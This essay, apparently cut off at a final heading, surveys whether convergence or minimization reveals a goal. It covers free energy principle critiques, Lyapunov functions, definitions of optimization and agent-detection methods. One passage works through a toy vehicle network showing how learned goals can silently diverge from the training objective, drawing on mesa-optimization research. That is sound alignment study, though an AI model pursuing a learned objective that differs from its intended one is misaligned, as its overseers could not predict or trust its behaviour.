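Friston argued in 2013 that blankets should arise wherever parts of a system interact only over short distances. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the literature used two definitions of a blanket. In one, the inside and outside don't directly influence each other. In the other, they are statistically independent given the blanket. They prove that neither definition implies the other.

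The rooms show how the two come apart. Insulate them from each other, and let the middle room's thermometer control the heating in the outer two:

db/dt = −b,  dy/dt = b − y,  dx/dt = b − x.

The outer rooms don't influence each other, but their temperatures still have a correlation of 0.2 at any fixed b. If the middle room was hot until recently, both outer rooms are still warm, and you can't tell this from the middle room's present temperature.

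The derivation also requires that the circulating part of the motion not couple the internal, external and blanket states to one another. Aguilera and colleagues found that in weakly coupled linear systems, this requirement forces the interactions between these groups to be symmetric. Four rooms in a row, in the order external, sensory, active, internal, meet the requirement, but then the sensory room has no direct effect on the internal one. Biehl and colleagues prove that this happens generally when a system meets both the requirement and the ban on direct influence, and they doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names. Living things typically affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them, so Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the principle, as then formulated, excludes many common biological structures.

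The conclusion may not follow even when the conditions hold. Friston argued in 2013 that the beliefs encoded by the internal states must equal the correct distribution of the external states. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket but have no beliefs of the required kind, and others where such beliefs can be arbitrarily far from correct.

Later versions base the belief on the most likely internal state given the blanket. For the three original rooms this is b/2, which anyone can compute from the middle room alone. Biehl and colleagues therefore ask in what sense the internal states hold the belief. They call the later version a different proposal, which their counterexamples do not cover. They also do not criticize models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy.

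Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem in the later version. The derivation equates the rate of change of the most likely state with the average rate of change at a given blanket state. In the original rooms, the most likely y is b/2, which changes whenever b does, but the average of dy/dt at a given b is b − 2(b/2), which is always zero. In another of their examples, a two-variable system spirals toward its resting point while the average flow points away from that point.

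### The defenders' replies

Some of the principle's proponents had by then adopted a weaker reading, in which a system makes inferences only on average over many trajectories. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms on average maximize their fitness, which tells us little about what any one organism will do next.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) reply that the critique misinterprets surprise and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. They still credit it with improving everyone's understanding of the principle. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that the derivations he discusses are largely correct, and that a version of the principle based on densities over states is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths would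 recover the principle's explanatory power.

Recent papers still use the cautious wording. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, says one can model a system that maintains its structure "as if" it minimized free energy. The three rooms do perform inference in this sense, but the heat equations already predict everything they will do. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, uses Markov blankets and active inference but calls them "derived redescriptions" and denies that having a blanket is enough to make something an agent.

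Whether a particular blanket exists is still a factual question. Pearson (2026) tested for one in a simulation in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* Two chemicals react and diffuse, forming spots that grow, compete, divide and die. Pearson measured the average concentration of one chemical in each spot's core and in a ring just outside the spot, and used the flow of both chemicals across the boundary as the proposed blanket.

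Over about 96,000 observations, the core and ring shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit). Taking a perfect blanket into account would reduce this to zero, but taking the flow into account raised it to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so if we know the flow, the concentration on one side helps us estimate the other. Using the concentrations at the boundary instead of the flow gave 0.061. A band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius did screen the core from everything beyond it, but Pearson notes that this would happen in any field with short-range interactions.

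Other choices of internal, external and blanket states might still work. Pearson kept the flow as his blanket because earlier critics had argued that one can impose a blanket on any dynamics after the fact, and searching for the variable that screens best would invite that objection.

### Consistent beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when it is coherent to attribute beliefs to a system. Their "machine" is anything whose state changes, possibly at random, in response to inputs. An interpretation consists of a model of a hidden world that could be producing the inputs and a map that assigns each state of the machine a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden world's states. The interpretation is consistent if every input that the model allows moves the machine to a state whose belief is the old belief updated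 by Bayes' theorem.

In one of their examples, a machine counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. We can interpret the machine as estimating the bias of a coin, with every bias considered equally likely at the start. After 3 heads and 1 tail, it gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. We can also interpret it as believing that the coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with even odds at the start. Each head doubles the odds of the first possibility and each tail halves them, so after the same four tosses the odds are 4 to 1 and the chance of heads is 0.6. After 30 heads and 28 tails, the first interpretation gives about 0.52 and the second still gives 0.6.

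Both interpretations are consistent with everything the counters do, so one machine can have several sets of beliefs that disagree about what will happen next. Virgo and colleagues conclude that its internal dynamics cannot show which set is correct, though they allow that a designer's intention or evolutionary history might. The beliefs can also be false, because the inputs may not come from a coin. The free energy principle, by contrast, derives its model from the steady state of the system and its actual environment.

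Consistency does exclude some interpretations. Every machine has a trivial consistent interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn, but a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial one only if some input makes some change of state impossible.

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that one can always *interpret* a good regulator as having a model, in which a belief is just a set of states that the environment might be in. An observer chooses which joint states of agent and environment count as good, and the agent is a good regulator if the set of good states has a non-empty subset that the joint state never leaves once it has entered.

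Lyapunov functions provide such sets. We can observe the damped spiral at regular intervals and treat x as an agent and y as its environment, each sensing the other's value. The distance from the origin always falls, so a state inside the circle of radius 1 stays inside it. When x is 0.6, we can say the agent believes y is between −0.8 and 0.8. The agent's beliefs are true at every step and update consistently, because the definition lets an agent forget information as long as it never rules out a state that is still possible. We could also make y the agent, or get different beliefs by using the level curves of another Lyapunov function.

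The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has a single state and therefore a single belief that never changes. A detective is also a regulator, but the beliefs attributed to a detective change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues place most systems of interest somewhere between the two. They say that the observer has to choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it, and that none of these choices seems to be a property of the system alone. They suggest that scoring the possible choices numerically could reduce the observer's role, but they don't propose a score. They also don't know whether their theorem has a precise connection to the free energy principle.

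## The argument that minimization does not reveal a goal

Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose what a regulator is trying to do. Others think the dynamics determine the goal. According to *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023), "The end state itself is the goal."

Lyapunov functions may seem to support this view, because we can describe every system that settles as minimizing something. The argument against it runs as follows:

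1. Every asymptotically stable system has a function that falls along its trajectories.
2. If having such a function is enough to make a system a minimizer, every asymptotically stable system is a minimizer.
3. Some asymptotically stable systems, such as a ball in a bowl with friction, have no goal.
4. So the fact that a system is a minimizer does not show that it has a goal. And because many functions fall along the same trajectories, it does not show which goal the system has, if it has one.

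A goal here means a target that the system's own workings use to select its behaviour.

The first premise is the converse theorem, which holds if the rule of motion is continuous and does not change with time. The second follows from the first. The damped spiral illustrates the last part of the conclusion, because x² + y²/2 and x² + 2y² both fall along all its trajectories but rank (1, 0) and (0, 1.2) in opposite orders. The disputes are mostly about what "minimizer" should mean and whether the ball really has no goal.

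Many stable systems could have goals even if the conclusion is true. Suppose that 20 out of 100 stable systems do. All 100 have Lyapunov functions, so if we learn that one of them has such a function, the chance that it has a goal is still 20 per cent. Stability itself can be evidence of a goal. If half of all systems with goals are stable, but only a tenth of those without, then learning that a system is stable multiplies the odds that it has a goal by five. Learning that it also has a Lyapunov function doesn't change those odds any further.

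### Two meanings of "minimizer"

One response is to require more of a minimizer than a function that decreases as the system runs. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier doesn't generally optimize anything when it labels a picture. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic".

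Under this stricter definition, an optimizer must carry out a search and store an objective. The converse theorem guarantees neither, so it does not show that every stable system is an optimizer. Anyone who infers a goal from stability is therefore using "optimizer" in two senses. Stability shows only that the system is an optimizer in the weaker sense of minimizing some function, but a goal could follow only from the stricter sense.

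Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's behavioural objective as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. They write that arguably even a brick has one, because we can give it a score of 1 for doing what it in fact does and 0 for anything else. The running cost (u + 1.5x)², which made the controller u = −1.5x optimal, is similar because it is zero when the controller does what it in fact does and positive otherwise.

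Another definition counts a system as optimizing a quantity if the quantity is higher than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. The AI researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples. By this definition, a bottle cap would be optimizing the amount of water in the bottle, because the water would spill or evaporate without the cap. Filan's liver would also be optimizing his bank balance, because he could not earn money without it.

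The definition also misses real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is not trying to lose.

The liver example has a counterpart for Lyapunov functions, which depend on the state of the whole system. The damped spiral always lowers (x² + y²)/2, but x²/2 and y²/2 each rise at times. At (0.2, −1), for example, x²/2 rises at a rate of 0.36. So a fall in V doesn't show which part of the system, if any, is doing the minimizing.

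A successful explanation by optimization does not prove that optimization took place. In most texts, a few words are very common and most are rare, in a regular pattern called Zipf's law. Holme (2025), in *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, recounts how Benoit Mandelbrot derived such patterns from the idea that people make language efficient, while Herbert Simon derived similar ones from random growth without any purpose. Holme thinks neither kind of model fully explains the law. He argues that anyone who explains something by optimization must show "that optimization is happening", not just assume it.

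But Hubinger and colleagues' definition may be too strict. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which compares candidates before choosing one, from control, which adjusts a single course along the way. Demski notes that their definition covers only selection, and doubts that it should. A guided missile could correct its course towards a target without comparing two possible courses.

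### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large basin of attraction towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not require the system to perform a search.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate of x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a thousandth of the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the next steps correct it, though for fewer values than Flint suggests. Overwriting the estimate with −1 sends it to −√2, and overwriting it with 30 makes it swing ever further from zero.

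The program also has a line that calculates (x² − 2)² at each step, but no other line uses the result. The program computes its steps from a separate formula for the slope, so deleting that line would not change the answer. A system can therefore contain an explicit objective that has no effect on its behaviour.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system under Flint's definition because it still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed, though it wouldn't if someone changed it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. He considers the ball alone a weak case of optimization and the ball with the robot a stronger one, with a continuous range in between.

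This doesn't commit Flint to saying that the ball has a goal, because he treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. A growing tree, for example, is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. He also points out that a tiny change to the robot's memory could give it a different target, while no tiny change would do this for the ball. So Flint can accept the whole argument.

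He excludes the bottle cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If a water molecule got out, nothing would bring it back. In the liver example, he says that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system. He compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

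Flint argues that billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But this depends on what counts as the target. Suppose the state includes the balls' velocities and the target is that every ball is at rest, wherever it is. The balls reach this target from every starting state, and their total kinetic energy never rises on the way. The states at rest are also a tiny fraction of all possible states. Flint can't object that this target set has many members, because he allows a tree's target set to include every shape the full-grown tree might have.

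In a review that appears below *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the state inside the basin, the system will converge anyway, so Flint has just defined an attractor. She thinks this definition leaves out learning, an essential feature of agents. An agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. If we ignore learning, she says, the dangers of "optimization" will include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from the dangers of AI.

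A ball reaches the bottom of many different bowls, so success in a whole class of worlds is not enough to show that a system has a goal. The ball does not count as having one because it never learns anything about the bowl.

### Attractors that need a supply of energy

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system can stay in such an attractor only with a continuing supply of energy or matter, as a flame needs fuel and air. He argues that these attractors explain the features by which people recognize goals, such as reaching the same end from different starting points and compensating for disturbances. A ball at the bottom of a bowl needs no such supply to stay there, so on this account it has no goal.

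Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, which Heylighen wrote with Cliff Joslyn, similarly distinguishes a merely stable system, which returns to equilibrium without doing any work, from a goal-directed system, which has to act to reach and keep a goal that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

Heylighen therefore doesn't infer goals from convergence alone. Let x be the difference between a temperature and its resting value, and suppose dx/dt = −3x. This could describe a cup of tea cooling to the temperature of the room, or a room that a heater keeps warm. In both cases x² falls in the same way. To find out which system is far from equilibrium, we have to look for a power supply, which the equation doesn't include.

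A supply of energy is probably not enough to give a system a goal. The whirlpool in a draining bath exists only while water flows through it, and it forms again if someone stirs the water, yet few people would say that it has a goal. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021), which Heylighen wrote with Busseniers and Veloz, also requires the system to choose its direction, or at least appear to, unlike a leaf blown by the wind. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes that goals emerge by degrees, when far-from-equilibrium systems acquire reliable information about their surroundings and use it to control what keeps them going. A Lyapunov function does not show whether a system meets these conditions.

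### The marble in the bowl

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers and scientists tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, started with two properties. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances. The kidneys and muscles of a mammal show both properties when they keep the water content of its blood near 90 per cent, but so does a marble when it returns to the bottom of a bowl.

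Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. One could accept that the marble has a goal, but Nagel saw that almost every process would then have one, and calling something goal-directed would no longer distinguish it from anything. Someone who accepts this can reject the argument's third premise, but for them "it has a goal" means little more than "it settles". They also still have to say which of the system's Lyapunov functions, if any, describes its goal.

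Bedau considers six conditions that might exclude the marble by requiring a more complicated system, and finds a counterexample or other fault in each. If the system must depend on two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length changes with temperature. If two independent forces must restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.

Nagel later required that the restoring forces balance the disturbing ones because of the system's own structure, and not just because of the laws of nature. Disconnecting a steam engine's Watt governor, for instance, destroys the balance. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl that holds a marble destroys the marble's balance too. He also argues against requiring the causes to be complex and indirect, using the example of a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

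Bedau thinks the marble lacks the value that goal-directedness requires. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would move as before and have the same Lyapunov functions, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its behaviour would benefit the animal. Bedau concludes that a system's internal dynamics do not determine whether its behaviour is goal-directed.

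That is a stronger claim than the conclusion of the numbered argument, and the example only partly supports it. The marble's dynamics stay the same, but the animal has its own dynamics, which might make the difference. Bedau answers that a marble in a bowl could also be part of a complex solar system without acquiring a goal. This proves only that some kinds of complexity are not enough to produce a goal. Benefit also seems a poor test for some goals, because people can pursue things that benefit nobody.

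Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also thinks behavioural definitions have failed. He argues that none of them can exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process, and explain how an animal, such as a salmon whose home stream has dried up, can have a goal it never reaches. He concludes that goal-directedness can be defended as an objective feature of the world only if goal-directed processes share something in their internal mechanisms. Otherwise, people may just be projecting it onto nature.

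### Chaotic and conservative systems

One objection to the argument is that describing a system as a minimizer must be informative, because some systems don't fit the description. A frictionless pendulum has no strict Lyapunov function, and neither does the motion on a chaotic attractor.

The argument is correct. If we learn that an unfamiliar system has a strict Lyapunov function with its minimum at a certain state, we can conclude that nearby trajectories converge to that state. We could conclude the same from learning that the state is asymptotically stable, since each fact implies the other. The Lyapunov function therefore lets us distinguish systems that settle from systems that don't, but it doesn't let us identify which systems have goals.

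Settling is not sufficient for having a goal, and it is probably not necessary either. A Watt governor with too little friction has the same set speed as one that works, but the engine's speed swings more and more widely around it. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) discusses similar machines that consistently overshoot their targets, as part of what he calls the problem of failure. Other goals have no resting state. Flint's example is a person trying to make money, since there is no amount at which the process has to stop.

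### Short functions that predict well

A more promising objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. According to Okasha, Dennett thinks the only question is whether this stance is useful, and that it is a mistake to ask whether an animal's behaviour *really* comes from such states. If he is right, there might be nothing more to having a goal than behaving in a way that a short function V predicts well.

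Some functions do shorten the description of a system. A linear system with 100 variables generally takes 10,000 numbers to specify. If it follows ordinary steepest descent on a quadratic function, the 5,050 coefficients of that function are enough. Other functions predict much less. We can know that the damped spiral lowers (x² + y²)/2 without knowing how fast it turns or in which direction.

Even a short function that predicts everything a system does need not indicate a goal. A ball sinking through thick honey down the side of a bowl moves, to a good approximation, by steepest descent on its potential energy. This describes its whole path, but so does the statement that gravity pulls the ball while the honey resists. Both lead to the same equation, so attributing a goal to the ball doesn't make its path any easier to predict. Attributing a goal to a chess program does make its moves much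 easier to predict, because someone who knows only that it is playing to win can predict that it will probably take an undefended queen, without reading its code.

A better test is whether attributing a goal to a system gives a shorter description than its physics or code does. This excludes the ball, and also the brick, whose behavioural objective takes as long to describe as its behaviour. The existence of V does not distinguish the ball from many goal-directed systems, because they have one too. The test's weakness is that its result depends on the observer. An observer who could run the chess program's code in advance would no longer need to mention winning, although the program would still be searching for winning moves.

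Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to which goal a system has. In a comment on Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a reader recommends attributing only simple goals, an approach the reader credits to Kosoy, but also describes a case where it fails. Alice has lived her whole life in a room with a button. People outside have given her seemingly overwhelming evidence that pressing the button creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we look for a simple goal that fits the results, we will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

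To avoid this mistake, we have to know what Alice believes, and the commenter sees two options. We could assume that all agents start from the same beliefs, but then any agent that starts from different ones will look foolish. Or we could try to extract Alice's beliefs from Alice, but nobody has a general method for that. Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that simplicity hardly helps to distinguish a planner's reward from its negative points to the same difficulty.

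### The resting state as the goal

All the strict Lyapunov functions of a system have their minimum at the same resting state, which the dynamics determine. One could therefore concede that the choice of V is arbitrary and still call the resting state the goal. But then the system's convergence identifies the goal, and describing the system as minimizing V adds nothing.

The proposal also faces the problem that a resting state specifies the value of every variable in the system, while a goal usually concerns only some of them. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water every day. The philosopher Larry Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, and that experiments with artificial light can establish this. Okasha agrees that they respond mainly to light, but thinks the benefit probably comes from something that goes with it, such as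 avoiding predators. At the depth where the plankton settle, the light and the risk from predators both have particular values, so we can't tell from the depth alone which of them matters to the plankton.

Goals that an animal never reaches are a further problem. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler: a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. The cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also that of catching a bird. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't settle which goal it has. It would chase the mouse, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared instead, and this doesn't mean that it was waiting for cream. And if its owner offered it salmon just as the mouse came out, it might ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one.

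What a system settles into also depends on how long we watch it. Flint describes a group of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power and materials. They build a house, and if someone removes a wall at night, they replace it. But when the power and food run out, the builders die, and over a very long time everything in the chamber decays into a nearly uniform gas, which is the chamber's long-run attractor. Flint suggests supplying power from outside or counting only what happens up to some time T. Both are reasonable, but the observer chooses T, and that choice determines whether the chamber's "goal" is a house or a gas.

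### Three falling quantities in a trained network

A trained neural network can involve three quantities that fall, each in a different space. During training, the loss falls as the weights change. In some networks, such as Hopfield's model of memory, an energy falls as the activations settle while the weights stay constant. When a network controls something, its behaviour may lower a quantity in the world, such as the distance to a door.

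Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to red things, and it would get the same training reward either way. With a very small network, all three quantities can be calculated for a case like this.

Let a vehicle at position s drive along a straight track. There is a door at D and a red object at R. The network has a single neuron with activity a and two weights, w₁ and w₂:

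da/dt = −a + w₁(D − s) + w₂(R − s).

The activity sets the vehicle's velocity, so ds/dt = a. We assume that the activity settles much faster than the vehicle moves.

In training, the door is the red object, so D = R. The correct velocity is D − s, which takes the vehicle to the door, and the network produces (w₁ + w₂)(D − s). Up to a constant factor, the average squared error is

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

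Gradient descent on L changes both weights at the same rate, so their difference stays fixed while their sum goes to 1. Weights that start at (0.5, −0.5) end at (1, 0), and weights that start at (−0.5, 0.5) end at (0, 1). The loss is the same for both networks throughout training and ends at zero.

If the door is instead blue and at 0, with a separate red object at 10, the network with weights (1, 0) drives to the door and the one with weights (0, 1) drives to the red object. A third network, trained throughout on the same loss but from initial weights of (0, 0), ends with weights (0.5, 0.5), and its vehicle stops at 5, where there is nothing. So the training loss does not determine which quantity the vehicle's behaviour will lower, although we can infer from it that all three vehicles reach the door when the door is red.

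The energy over activations is

E = ½[a − w₁(D − s) − w₂(R − s)]².

With the inputs held constant, the activity follows steepest descent on the energy E. If we reverse the connection to the wheels, so that ds/dt = −a, the vehicle drives away from whatever it used to approach. But E has the same formula and still falls as the activity settles, so we can't tell from E what effect the activity has on the world.

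We also can't infer an energy from the driving, because a circuit that calculates the velocity in a single step would drive the same way but have no settling activity for an energy to describe. Most language models resemble this circuit in that they process each piece of text through a fixed number of layers and don't wait for their activations to settle. We can't infer the loss from the driving either, because the weights (1, 0) could have come from the training described above, from training with doors of many colours, or from an engineer who typed them in.

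The energy and the loss are just as independent of each other. The formula for E contains the weights, but many different losses have their minimum at the same weights. The same loss can also train either the network that settles or the circuit that doesn't.

None of the three quantities is an objective that the network uses to choose between actions. Hubinger and colleagues call such an objective a mesa-objective and distinguish it from the base objective, which training uses to select the network. Our vehicle has no mesa-objective, because it never compares possible actions. An energy could be a mesa-objective if the activations represented candidate actions and the energy measured how good they were, but we can't determine this from the fact that E falls.

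After training, a network's output no longer depends on the base objective. To predict where the vehicle will go when the door is blue, we have to examine w₁ and w₂ separately, or move the door away from the red object and watch where the vehicle goes.

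## What has to be added to convergence to identify a goal

A ball in a bowl, a thermostat and a trained network can all converge to a target, and for each we can find a function that decreases as it does so. Researchers have proposed extra conditions that might show which of them has a goal. We could ask whether a small change inside the system gives it a new target, whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects, whether assuming a goal helps to predict its behaviour, or whether some part of it represents the target.

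### Retargetability

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines optimizing systems by their basins of attraction and also asks how easily someone could change their targets. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different set of target configurations while leaving it an optimizing system. A tiny change to a robot's memory could do this, but no tiny change could retarget a ball in a valley. Flint places trees in between, because changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells.

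A thermostat passes this test. Suppose the temperature x of a room obeys dx/dt = −3(x − c), where c is the setting on the dial. A slight turn of the dial changes c by several degrees. The same equation can describe a ball sinking through thick honey to the bottom of a bowl at position c, but changing c by a metre then requires moving the bowl by a metre. The Lyapunov function (x − c)² falls in the same way in both cases. Retargetability therefore depends on how large a physical change it takes to alter c, which the equation and its Lyapunov functions leave out.

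However, systems without goals can also pass this test. A loose railway wagon rolling down a slope towards a junction passes it, though the wagon has no more of a goal than the ball does. Beyond the junction, each of two tracks dips into a hollow, and the wagon comes to rest in one of them. Moving the switch rails by a few centimetres changes which one. If a computer controls the switch, changing a single bit of its memory is enough.

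The switch offers only two destinations, both built into the track, while the robot's memory can specify any place in the room. This difference doesn't settle which of them has a goal, because a system can have a goal without having many possible goals. A homing pigeon is trying to reach its own loft, even if nobody knows a small change to its brain that would send it to another one. A network might also store its target in several places, so that no single small change redirects it completely.

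### Counterfactual adaptation

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would choose a different policy once its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

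Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The mouse would do better to choose left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse the opposite way.

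To turn this into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues separate what happens on one occasion from the standing rules, which they call mechanisms. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese belong to a single occasion. The mechanisms are the chance of slipping, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and checks whether its decision rule changes.

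Further checks identify the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to getting the cheese. If its choice has no effect on anything, it should stop adapting altogether. If its decision rule still changed, the reason would be something other than the consequences of the choice.

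This last check excludes the ball. Reshaping the bowl changes how strongly the ball is pulled at each position, which one might call a change in the ball's rule. But the pull at each position depends on the bowl's shape in exactly the same way when we clamp the ball so that the pull can't move it.

The thermostat fails too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent on their definition once its weights are frozen, but the policy together with its training is.

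Some frozen networks can adapt without retraining. For example, a language model told in its prompt that two controls have been swapped might then use them correctly. The small vehicle that drove to doors can't do this. If we reverse the connection to its wheels after training, it drives away from the door. If we had reversed the connection before training, gradient descent would have produced weights that sum to −1 instead of 1, and the vehicle would have reached the door.

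If the test includes the process that created the vehicle, it identifies the goal of the vehicle and its training together, which adapt to reduce the training loss. That loss was the same for the vehicle that goes to doors, the one that goes to red objects and the one that stops halfway between them, so we can't use the test to predict where a particular vehicle will go when the door is blue. The rock also becomes a problem again, because if a plumber chose it to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together count as an agent.

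Whether the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent also depends on which variables the experimenter labels as mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mouse that can tell which side the cheese is on and always goes there. If we treat the side as something that varies from one occasion to the next, the mouse has one fixed rule, "go to the side with the cheese". If we treat the side as a mechanism, the mouse has the rule "go left" in one world and "go right" in another, so it adapts. The procedure finds an agent only in the second description, although the mouse does the same thing in both.

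Kenton and colleagues point out that the result depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of their icy floor leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. The level of detail also matters for a trained agent, as they show with the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses actions according to these estimates. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor that seeks high estimates and a critic that seeks accurate ones. A coarser model contains a single agent that seeks reward. They regard both models as accurate, so an experimenter must choose a level of detail before asking what the goal is.

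### Predicting behaviour as a device or as an agent

We saw earlier that attributing a goal to a chess program makes it easier to predict, while attributing one to a ball doesn't. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which more or less successfully maximizes a utility function. Let M_d be the probability that the device description gives to the observed actions, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the corresponding probability for agents. If neither description is favoured in advance, then

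P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The next move of every device they considered depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Every agent tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives the description length of each path, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a shorter length means a better prediction.

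| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead, and describing it as trying to win is far easier than listing its weights.

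A ball that rolled down a gutter to the balloon along the same path as the triangle would get the same odds, though. The calculation uses only the path, and none of the devices on the list can respond to a slope, so the ball also comes out as an agent at 940 to 1. An observer who knew about the gutter would add devices that respond to slopes, and the odds could then favor a device over an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer's list in this way, and they call it subjective.

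The list of agents matters in the same way. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to a different one. Its path had a cost of 92.14 as the path of an agent with a single goal and 64.49 as that of a device, so the triangle counted as a device. Allowing agents to change goals along the way lowered the agent cost to 30.30, and the triangle then counted as an agent.

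Another difficulty arises if the list of devices includes every computer program, because some of those programs contain a planner and a utility function. An agent's description as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most a fixed amount, the length of the planner, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run, so that the penalty covers the time a device spends planning.

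Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. If a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten. Because the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, it may also classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

### How much a utility function predicts

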